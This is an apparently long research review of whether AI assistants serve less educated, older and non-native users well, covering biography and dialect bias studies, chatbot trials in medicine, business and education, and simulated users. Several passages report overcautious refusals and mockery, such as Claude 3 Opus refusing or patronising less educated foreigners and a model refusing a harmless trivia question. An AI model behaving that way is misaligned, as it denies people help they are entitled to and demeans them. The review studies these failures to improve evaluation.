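| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
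| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 25.5 points lower on SciQ for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one, while the gap between the two Americans was only 2.4 points. GPT-4's scores hardly changed with any of the four biographies. Llama 3 scored lower on SciQ with every biography than without one, and it did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one. These four biographies therefore don't support a general rule that less educated users get worse answers.

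Other biographies gave more consistent results. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for people whom GPT-4 had described as "very uneducated". In another set, with men and women from the US, Iran and China, GPT-4's SciQ accuracy fell by two or three points for each of the less educated people. Claude 3 Opus scored about 80% on SciQ for the less educated Iranians in this set, compared with 69% in the table, even though the biographies had the same schooling and country. Scores therefore depend heavily on the biography's other details.

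Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. But it refused only 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans, so less education alone did not raise the refusal rate. Refusals also lower the model's accuracy, because an unanswered question doesn't count as correct. GPT-4 refused at most 0.2% of questions from any group, and Llama 3 less than 2%.

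The researchers also read Claude's refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. MIT News' *Study* (2026) also describes the 43.7% as a share of refusals, not of all answers. If the same share held for less educated foreigners, about one in 20 of their questions would have got such a reply.

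Poole-Dayan and colleagues' extended version (2024) includes some of these replies. When asked a SciQ question about which type of bomb releases an especially large share of its energy as heat, Claude answered "nuclear" if the prompt had no biography. When the biography described a man from a Russian village, Claude said it was uncomfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Other replies imitated broken English. A few of these contained the correct answer, so refusals and rude answers can be hard to tell apart.

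Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that preference training is partly responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model could learn from this to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Training might also teach a model to withhold answers from people it might mislead. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment tested only finished models, so it can't separate the effects of preference training from those of prejudices in the text the models learned from earlier.

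### How much like these characters is a real user?

One of the less educated characters is Jimmy from small-town Texas, who didn't get much "schoolin'", hunts, fishes, whittles and fixes old cars. Another is Alexei, who does much the same in a Russian village and describes it in broken English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the generated biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. In one experiment they adapted the biographies of real doctoral students, but they couldn't find suitable real biographies of people with little education.

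A model may also treat the caricature as role-play and continue in Jimmy's voice, which would explain some of the mockery without any judgement about what Jimmy can understand.

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot like this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to memory features, such as ChatGPT's, which store personal details and bring them into later conversations. That is a fair point about regular users, but an assistant has no memories of someone using it for the first time. The test was also multiple choice, which makes errors easy to count but shows little about how well a model explains something or guides a person through a task.

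Jimmy and Alexei also combine what people say about themselves with how they write, and these two cues need separate tests. For Rosa, writing style probably matters more at first, because it is in every message, while her schooling would come up only by chance. She might well write "I'm retired and no good with phones", but that could help her if the assistant responds with simpler steps. What she says about herself would matter more once an assistant had stored facts about her.

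### Later tests of what people say about themselves

None of the later studies repeated these biographies on newer models, so we have to infer the trend from similar experiments. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) put one-line descriptions of the asker before factual questions. On biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 31.0% of the time for askers with a basic reading level and 40.8% for advanced readers. Its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 51.1% and 52.2%.

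A gap remained on very hard science questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.5% for basic readers and 53.8% for advanced ones. The sample description of a basic reader is a young student, though, and a model may treat a child differently from an adult who left school early. Some gaps were also reversed. Claude 3 Sonnet scored higher on the biomedical questions for people with little authority, such as high school students (49.2%), than for senior experts (44.6%).

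Many errors had nothing to do with education. Models sometimes declined to answer because the question didn't seem to fit the person. In one case, a self-described safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, and the model replied that it couldn't help with illegal activities. (The answer is Greece.)

In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler cue: "I am" followed by one of 18 identities, including three levels of education. The accuracy of Llama 3.3, a model from late 2024, differed by at most 3.8 points between identities on TruthfulQA. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity, to distinguish true answers from false ones. It was right 86–87% of the time whichever identity was stated. The identity therefore seems to affect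 what the model writes without changing the knowledge it holds.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) directly compared the effects of stated identity and dialect by asking two 2025 models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no introduction but gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the stated identity was "Black" instead of "White".

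Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that gets past a model's safeguards, but their counts suggest that most of the drop in refusals came from leaving out the introduction in which users stated their identity. Nearly all the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Out of about 2,200 requests per group, Gemma produced 630 evasions for people who said they were Black, 116 for African American Vernacular English and 95 for standard English with no introduction. Only Singlish, with 16 evasions, had clearly fewer than standard English.

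This tested race and nationality, not education, and one reworded sentence is weak evidence of how well AI systems answer real speakers of these dialects.

### Later tests of how people write

In the medical test by Jin and colleagues, low-literacy wording that kept every fact lowered a recent model's score by at most about one percentage point. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, found a much larger drop. They used software to rewrite exam questions in beginner-level English with errors typical of speakers of eight languages. ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% and 73.7%. Typing errors had a smaller effect, with even severe ones in otherwise standard English lowering accuracy only to 80.8%.

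The rewriting is the most likely reason that one study found a loss of one point and another a loss of 12 to 17. Exam questions often depend on exact terms, and software that rewrites them in beginner-level English may substitute vaguer ones, even though it is supposed to preserve the meaning. Part of the loss would then come from less clear questions. An evaluator could check this by giving both versions to human experts and seeing whether their scores also fell on the rewritten one.

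The loss was smaller on open-ended requests. A judge model chose ChatGPT-5.2's answers over reference answers 92% of the time for requests in standard English, 86% for those in beginner English and 91% for those with severe typing errors.

Earlier results probably overstate the effect of dialect. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), African American and Singaporean English lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, but these figures cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on those questions could only fall, and if a model guessed correctly in standard English and then wrongly in dialect, the change counted as harm from dialect. Accuracy across all questions fell by less. The models included small and older ones such as Gemma-2B and GPT-4o-mini.

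Most of what people type to AI systems is unlike an exam question. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used Chinese users' real requests for help with writing. A language model translated the requests into English of varying quality, and 34 models with downloadable weights answered them. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, depending on the aspect. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Going from worst to best on the most influential aspect would therefore raise the score by about 0.42 points, as much as using a model a hundred times larger.

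The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror poor organisation and limited vocabulary. This is a problem for someone who wants help with a job application because their English is weak.

Mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) and content (how relevant and well developed the ideas in the request were) mattered most. A request with thin content may give the model less information. Human checkers rated a sample of the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so missing information may explain part of the difference.

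### Fewer refusals, thinner answers

The most relevant evidence for Rosa comes from *MIRA*, in which Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned 60 low-risk health questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese. Half used medical terms and a clear structure, and half expressed the same need in less technical, less organised language. The prompts also varied between formal and casual wording, and none included a biography.

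The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost never avoided a question, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But the models left out slightly more when the wording of a question was less informed. On a five-point scale for missing content, where higher is worse, these answers scored 0.117 points higher on average, and they scored higher for all five models in both languages. Casual wording did not affect this score, so the models seem to respond to signs of limited medical knowledge rather than informality.

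The loss is small. The gap between the best and worst of the five models was 0.79 points, nearly seven times as large, so someone like Rosa would gain more from using a better model than from learning medical vocabulary. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the missing content affected what readers understood or did.

This is a large improvement on the mockery and refusals of Claude 3 Opus, though the test gave the models less reason to refuse because it included no biographies and only harmless health questions. The remaining problem is harder for a user to notice, because Rosa would know if an assistant refused to answer her, but not if it gave someone else an extra warning about when to see a doctor.

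### Telling a plainer answer from a worse one

A different answer isn't necessarily a worse one. Akpinar and colleagues argue that an assistant may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the person, but should keep the facts the same. Suppose the complete answer to a question about a bus pass has four parts: where to go, what to bring, the deadline and the fee. An evaluator can score content and reading difficulty separately, as in this invented example:

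| Answer | Content | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Renewal requires presentation of the existing pass and valid identification at the ticket office prior to the 31st, subject to a $5 fee." | 4 of 4 | Hard |
| "Take your old pass and your ID to the ticket office by the 31st. It costs $5." | 4 of 4 | Easy |
| "The people at the ticket office can help you with your pass." | 1 of 4 | Easy |

The second answer adapts well to Rosa, but the third loses content. The two would score equally well on readability alone, and a content score alone would not show why the second is better for Rosa than the first. A refusal would score zero for content, but the evaluator should also count refusals separately, because a refusal and a vague answer need different fixes.

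Some differences in answers could be either adaptation to the user or a loss of quality. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick 20 restaurants from a list that was half Indian and half American. The larger Llama 3.1 model picked about six more Indian restaurants when the request mixed Hindi and English than when it was in American English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed no significant difference. These results don't measure quality, because nobody asked what the diner wanted. The extra Indian restaurants would suit a diner who wanted Indian food, but for anyone else they would be a stereotype that takes up about six of the 20 places.

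The content checklist also needs to be chosen carefully. Xu and colleagues' rubric doesn't penalise plain wording, but its content criteria can include biological mechanisms, such as how certain cells release histamine during hives. Leaving that out for Rosa may be good judgement. They also found that the less informed wording got slightly fewer concrete next steps (0.078 points worse), which is harder to excuse. Rosa may even need more content than an expert, such as an explanation of what a verification code is. A better checklist would start from what the person needs to know to act, and would be written partly by people like her.

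Judges scoring an answer's content should not know who asked the question. Akpinar and colleagues gave their judge model a description of the asker, which it needed to assess whether an answer suited that person. But a judge with the same biases as the assistant could rate a thin answer as suitable for a poorly educated reader.

Averaging across groups can also hide a large disadvantage for one of them. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation* summarises inequality as the average distance between each group's score and the mean of all groups. If 17 groups score 80% and one scores 62%, the mean is 79%, and the average distance is only (17 × 1 + 17) / 18, or about 1.9 points, even though one group scores 18 points below the rest. Evaluators should therefore report the worst-off group's score as well.

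The same study offers a way to adapt an answer's style without losing content. The system removes irrelevant personal details from the question, answers what remains, then rewrites the answer for the reader. If a check finds that the rewrite changed the meaning, the user gets the unadapted answer. Removing the details cut the differences between identities by about three-quarters on average, and the rewriting step still produced easier text for a high school graduate than for someone with a PhD. Simply telling the model to adapt its style widened the differences in quality on two of three tests.

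Xu and colleagues tried a simpler fix, instructing the models to keep the medical content constant and change only the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers became more complete, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's became slightly less complete. These results are averages over all the prompts, so they don't show whether the gap between the two kinds of wording narrowed. But the instruction applies to everyone, whereas removing personal details wouldn't help Rosa if the only clue about her is the way she writes.

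## Do ordinary and inexperienced users get better results with AI help?

Sometimes they do, but an AI system that performs well alone can still be of little use to the person using it. In a large British trial, people using chatbots were worse at working out what might be wrong with a patient than people who looked it up as they usually would. Schoolchildren in Sierra Leone learned more mathematics when their teachers built an AI tutor into lessons. Among Kenyan business owners, AI advice seems to have harmed the weaker businesses and may have helped the stronger ones.

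These results come from randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the AI system and then measure how well everyone does. None of the trials set out to recruit first-time users, and the British and Kenyan participants were all already online.

### The Oxford medical trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and agreed on the best next step for each: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

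The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in up to two of these scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to join a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Everyone chose a next step and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers counted the named conditions as a correct answer if at least one was on the doctors' list.

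They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person involved:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one in their final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the best next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
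| Person picks the best next step | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers were correct. The control group also did better at naming the serious conditions a doctor would want to rule out.

No chatbot group differed reliably from the control group in choosing the next step. About 43% of all answers matched the doctors' choice, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Bean and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude, in an online summary, that people are better off not using chatbots, because the chatbots made no clear difference to the decision that matters most to a sick person.

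### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with people. This first drop, of about 26 percentage points, occurred before people had any good advice to follow.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

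These participants had all the symptoms in writing, mixed with irrelevant details about the patient's life, but they didn't know which parts mattered. The older adults who asked for help with their phones had much the same problem.

Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding on the brain. The one who added that the headache had started suddenly got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The other was told to lie down in a dark room. A sudden start is an important warning sign, so there was good reason to treat the two messages differently, although Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency. GPT-4o's mistake was advising the second person without asking how the headache began.

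The second loss was larger, at least 34 points. Many people saw a relevant condition in the conversation but left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

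A rough calculation suggests how much wrong suggestions can reduce accuracy. If each of the 69% of conversations that included a relevant condition also included one wrong condition, and people named one of the two at random, about 34% of people would answer correctly, which is close to the observed result.

The scoring may slightly exaggerate this loss, because wrong conditions carried no penalty and a longer list had more chances to include a correct one. The calculation also suggests that a chatbot could reduce the loss by explaining which possible condition is most dangerous and what would rule it out, which leaves the person with less guesswork than two names do.

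The models also made plain errors. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Some people coped well with mistakes, including one who steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone. Others limited the answers they got by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

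### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues chose 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's exam score with the scores of people who used that model. The models' exam scores exceeded their users' scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and for choosing the next step in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

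The exam scores also barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Some of that may be noise, since only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered bleeding on the brain. But adding more exam questions wouldn't test whether a model can get the relevant facts from a worried person.

The researchers then replaced the people with simulated patients. GPT-4o played someone with no medical knowledge, read a scenario, and consulted one of the three models in everyday language. Across 300 of these conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best next step 57.3% of the time, both well above the figures for real people.

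The simulated patients' scores were too high, and they were also of little use for identifying which scenarios real people would find hard. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than another at choosing the next step, real people scored only about three points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated for every model.

The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the best next step or none did, whereas real people given the same combination differed from one another. This was one simple simulation with a 2024 model, and a better simulation might reproduce human mistakes more closely.

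### Would newer models or other people do better?

All the participants came from Prolific, which attracts few beginners, and matching each group to the UK population by demographics doesn't correct for that. If beginners were as rare as in the American check of the site, fewer than 50 of the 997 people who received a chatbot were new to chatbots. The headline results are averages, so they mostly describe people who were comfortable online. Rosa would have had the same trouble choosing which symptoms to mention, and she would also have had trouble using the chat window.

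The models were already old when the article came out in February 2026, since people had taken part between August and October 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the old ones already named a relevant condition almost every time they were given the full scenario, so there was little room for improvement there. It matters more whether newer models are better at interviewing people and explaining their conclusions.

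A much larger Chinese trial could help answer this question. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* assigned 6,360 people to use a search engine, DeepSeek-v3 or DeepSeek-r1. Each person read one of 48 short cases, made a first guess without help, and answered again after using the assigned tool, which shows how much the tool changed their answer. The trial ran from April to July 2025, but its registry entry gives no results.

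Its rules also favoured practised participants. Only people with a good record on an online survey site could join, and the researchers excluded answers such as "don't know". They removed people who finished in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group, but only those who finished in under three minutes in the search group. If hurried people give worse answers, this difference could make DeepSeek look better than it is.

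More recent products still make mistakes even when tested without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians to test a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. No patients took part, so this result can't show whether people now lose less of the good advice a model can give.

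Two further trials will test possible remedies. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is recruiting people to compare a standard chatbot with a more structured one, designed to handle incomplete descriptions of symptoms and misunderstood advice. Capital Medical University's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* plans to give some people three minutes of instruction before they use ChatGPT or Gemini. The structured chatbot seems more likely to help someone like Rosa, because she wouldn't have to remember a lesson while ill.

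### Kenyan businesses and the problem of choosing advice

Choosing between good and bad suggestions is also difficult outside medicine. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave about half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4-based assistant they could consult through WhatsApp. The businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. One coffee seller asked how to refuse credit politely, because too many customers weren't paying.

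The trial ran from May to November 2023. The researchers asked about revenue and profit three times before people received the assistant and four times afterwards, and 97% of participants completed every survey.

The study found no clear effect on average, but the results differed greatly between weaker and stronger businesses. Those that had started in the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant (about 8% in an earlier version of the study), while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The loss is more certain than the gain, which could be due to chance.

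The difference in results came from which suggestions owners chose and put into practice. The weaker owners didn't ask noticeably worse questions or receive worse advice. Otis and colleagues contrast a generic suggestion to cut prices, which can hurt a business, with a more specific one to rent out new gaming accessories, which can help it. An owner who already understands the business is more likely to choose the second.

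This is a more serious failure than the one in the medical trial, because the assistant apparently left the weaker owners worse off than they would have been without it. But the participants' average age was about 26, nine in ten had at least started college, and 36% used ChatGPT every week before the trial. The study therefore can't show how the assistant would have affected a market trader who had never used a chatbot.

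### Mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone

The Sierra Leone trial had a better average result, and its students had far more help. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning, which asks students questions that lead them towards an answer, in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. The others had their normal lessons. The programme lasted eight weeks in each school.

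Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on the final test, after adjustment for their earlier scores. A gain of this size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

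Students with higher starting scores gained more. Google estimated a benefit of about 0.25 standard deviations for a student with an average starting score, about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above average, and 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below.

The benefit also seems to have come entirely from grade 8, where students gained about 0.35 standard deviations. Grade 7 students did slightly worse than students in normal lessons, though the trial had only 16 grade 7 classrooms. These findings may partly overlap, since grade 8 students have had another year of mathematics and probably started with higher scores.

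Reading ability, however, made no detectable difference to how much students benefited, even though many read English poorly. This is surprising for a tool that works mainly through text, but the way the lessons were run probably explains it. Teachers wrote the opening prompts, students shared a device in pairs, and several teachers paired stronger students with weaker ones. One student typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions. The teacher walked around helping anyone who was stuck, and a staff member at each school fixed technical problems.

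So the students had help with the steps where many users in the medical trial failed. Someone else had worked out how to begin, and a teacher was there to explain confusing answers. The result is good evidence for this whole way of teaching but much weaker evidence for Gemini alone, because the other classrooms didn't get tablets, pair work or redesigned lessons. It also doesn't show what would happen if a student took the tablet home.

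### When weaker performers gain more

AI help can benefit less skilled people most. Otis and colleagues contrast their results with studies of more clearly defined tasks, including *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). *Generative AI at Work* tracked 5,172 customer-support agents as a company gradually gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The company didn't randomise who got the assistant first, but the researchers could compare agents before and after they received it.

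The tool monitored each customer chat and suggested replies, so agents didn't have to think of what to ask it. Its suggestions covered a narrow set of problems that other agents had solved many times. A new agent could do well by accepting most of the suggestions, whereas a Kenyan shopkeeper had to decide which parts of very general advice applied to the shop.

If this explanation is right, weaker users should gain most when the assistant needs little from them and most of its suggestions are good. Renewing a bus pass could be such a task, because there are only a few correct ways to do it and an assistant that knew the local rules could take Rosa through one. If she asked whether to move in with her daughter, the benefit would depend much more on her own ability to sort through the advice.

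### Does experience with AI lead to better results?

The trials that checked offer little evidence that frequent chatbot users get more from an assistant than other people do. In Kenya, the assistant's effect didn't differ detectably between people who had used ChatGPT at least weekly and everyone else. However, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the comparison group mixed occasional users with any who had never tried ChatGPT.

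In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) asked 85 people to use GPT-4o to find five ways for a household to save energy. They grouped participants by self-reported knowledge of AI and of energy use in buildings, then compared the groups on 20 measures of their conversations and conclusions. The only significant difference was in the rate at which people identified appliances, and it was linked to knowledge of AI.

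With 20 measures, chance alone would produce about one such difference. Jung and colleagues suggest that language models may help equalise performance across levels of expertise. But nobody did the task without AI, so the groups might have performed as well as each other without it. With about 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed real differences.

People's existing knowledge or skills seem to have mattered more, at least in Kenya and Sierra Leone. This could sometimes help Rosa. After decades as a cleaner, she would probably spot bad advice about removing a stain sooner than Daniel would, even though he uses chatbots every day. But she would first have to get as far as reading the advice, and neither study compared people who could do that with people who couldn't.

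### What these trials measure that votes cannot

Preference votes compare chatbots only with each other, so they can't show that people would have done better with a leaflet, a search engine or a phone call. A trial with a control group can show this. In the medical trial, a leaderboard would have ranked one of the three chatbots first, but users of each chatbot named fewer relevant conditions than the control group did.

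In the same trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing afterwards than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at naming relevant conditions and no better at choosing what to do. They couldn't have known this, because people using a chatbot at home don't see the doctors' answers. If they had voted on the quality of the help, their votes would have wrongly favored the model.

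Trials like this needn't cost much per person. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for the 1,298 people in the final sample. That is roughly £1.20 per completed scenario, close to Lambert's figure of a dollar or more for a single human preference. The total cost was certainly higher, because seven doctors wrote and checked the scenarios and the researchers built and ran the trial. The Sierra Leone trial also needed devices, teacher training and a staff member at each of the 12 schools.

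The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. Suppose 40% of people renew their bus pass with one assistant and 45% with another. An evaluator would need about 1,500 people per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 40% and 60%, fewer than 100 per assistant would be enough. Trials are therefore poorly suited to ranking two nearly equal models, but they can detect, at a reasonable cost, the large failures that matter most to inexperienced people.

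Trials are also slow. In Sierra Leone, data collection finished in December 2025, and Google's report is dated May 2026. Gemini 3.0 Pro replaced 2.5 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial. A developer can't wait that long each time it chooses between two versions of a model, but it could run a trial once or twice a year to check whether the preference scores it uses every day still correspond to real benefits.

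### The first week of use

The Sierra Leone trial probably came closest to testing first-time users. In discussions afterwards, two teachers described it as their first experience of AI, and many of the students may also have been new to it. But Google compared subgroups by mathematics, reading, gender, age and grade, not by whether students had used AI before.

Its records show how much people's behaviour can change in a few weeks. In the first week, conversations in which students mainly wanted the solution accounted for 25% of messages. By the third week, that had fallen to 3%, and students were mostly trying to learn how to solve the problems. An AI model classified the conversations. The change may be due as much to the teachers as to the students, who had to come back for the next lesson.

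Rosa gave up after one unhelpful answer. A trial of first-time users would need to count people like her, who never return, as part of the result, because measuring only those still using the assistant after two months would leave them out. The trial would also need to report the first session separately and follow the remaining users for several weeks to capture those who improve with practice.

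## Can simulated users stand in for the missing people?

Simulated users can't yet stand in for the missing people. A simulated user is a language model that plays a person using an AI system, and an evaluator can run thousands of them overnight. But in comparisons with real people, simulated users have mostly been too polite and forthcoming, and one that was supposed to be bad at reading charts read them as well as a simulated expert. Simulators trained on real conversations are more convincing, but the conversations come from people who already use chatbots.

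Most of the real people in these comparisons were paid online participants.

### How to build a simulated Rosa

An evaluator starts with a persona and a task. For Rosa, the persona might be "a 71-year-old retired cleaner who has never used a chat assistant", and the task might be "renew your bus pass". A language model receives both and writes the first message as Rosa. The assistant and the model then take turns replying until the model ends the conversation or the conversation reaches a set length. A program or an LLM judge then scores the result.

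Some simulated users can also operate websites. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AMUSER, a system that sends simulated customers to the websites of banks and fashion retailers. A language model first works out what someone with a given persona would like, dislike and do. At each step, the simulated customer looks at the page and produces an action, a thought and an emotion. The system then turns this record into suggestions for improving the site.

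One AMUSER run cost $0.48, compared with $4.41 for an earlier text-only system. The Oxford medical trial paid its participants about £1.20 per scenario, so a simulated user isn't always much cheaper than a human participant. Simulation saves more time than money, because a developer can repeat the test whenever the assistant changes, without recruiting anyone.

GPT-5.4 judged about 45% of AMUSER's suggestions useful, compared with 14% of suggestions based only on the homepage's code. The researchers had checked its judgements against those of three doctoral students, but they didn't ask older customers whether the suggestions would help, even though they had designed the personas partly to capture the effects of age.

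### Replacing simulated customers with real ones

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results with simulated customers predict results with real ones. It used the retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service. The customer is given written instructions, such as to exchange a water bottle for a larger one, and the agent can look up and change orders. The agent succeeds only if the shop's database ends up exactly right and the customer has received all the required information. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-4o.

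The researchers first changed only the model that played the customer. Over all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when the customer was Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise the agent's score by almost nine points without improving the agent. The newer model may have seen the tasks in training, which could explain some of the difference.

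Then real people played the customer, with about 40 in most groups. The Americans were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. The participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34. Everyone was at least proficient in English. The researchers recruited the Nigerians through referrals and the other participants mainly through Prolific.

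Each person did four of 18 tasks. The researchers chose the 18 by running the benchmark five times with a simulated customer and picking three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of the five runs succeeded (zero to five).

### The calibration error

Average success rates can hide a simulator's mistakes. Suppose an assistant helps people with easy and hard bus-pass problems, and half of the conversations with real people concern each kind:

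| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with real people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The averages match perfectly, although the simulator is wrong about both kinds of task. Seshadri and colleagues therefore compare success at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

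Here hᵢ is the success rate with real people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the real people's conversations at that level. The bars mean the sign of the difference is ignored, and Σ adds the results for all levels. The error would be zero for a perfect simulator. In the example, it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20, or 20 points.

The real results had a similar pattern. On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. These averages differ by only about five points, but the calibration error was 15.1. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on the tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on those it had completed three times out of five.

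Some of this error probably comes from chance in the simulated runs. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks at the hardest level may have been easier than they looked.

### Which customers the simulator resembled

| Group | Calibration error | Success with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 11.7 | 50.6% |
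| Standard American English, 18–34 | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 11.3 | 52.2% |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 14.5 | 52.1% |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 20.3 | 39.4% |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 21.6 | 39.9% |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 20.5 | 33.4% |
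| India, 18–34 | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 17.6 | 43.7% |

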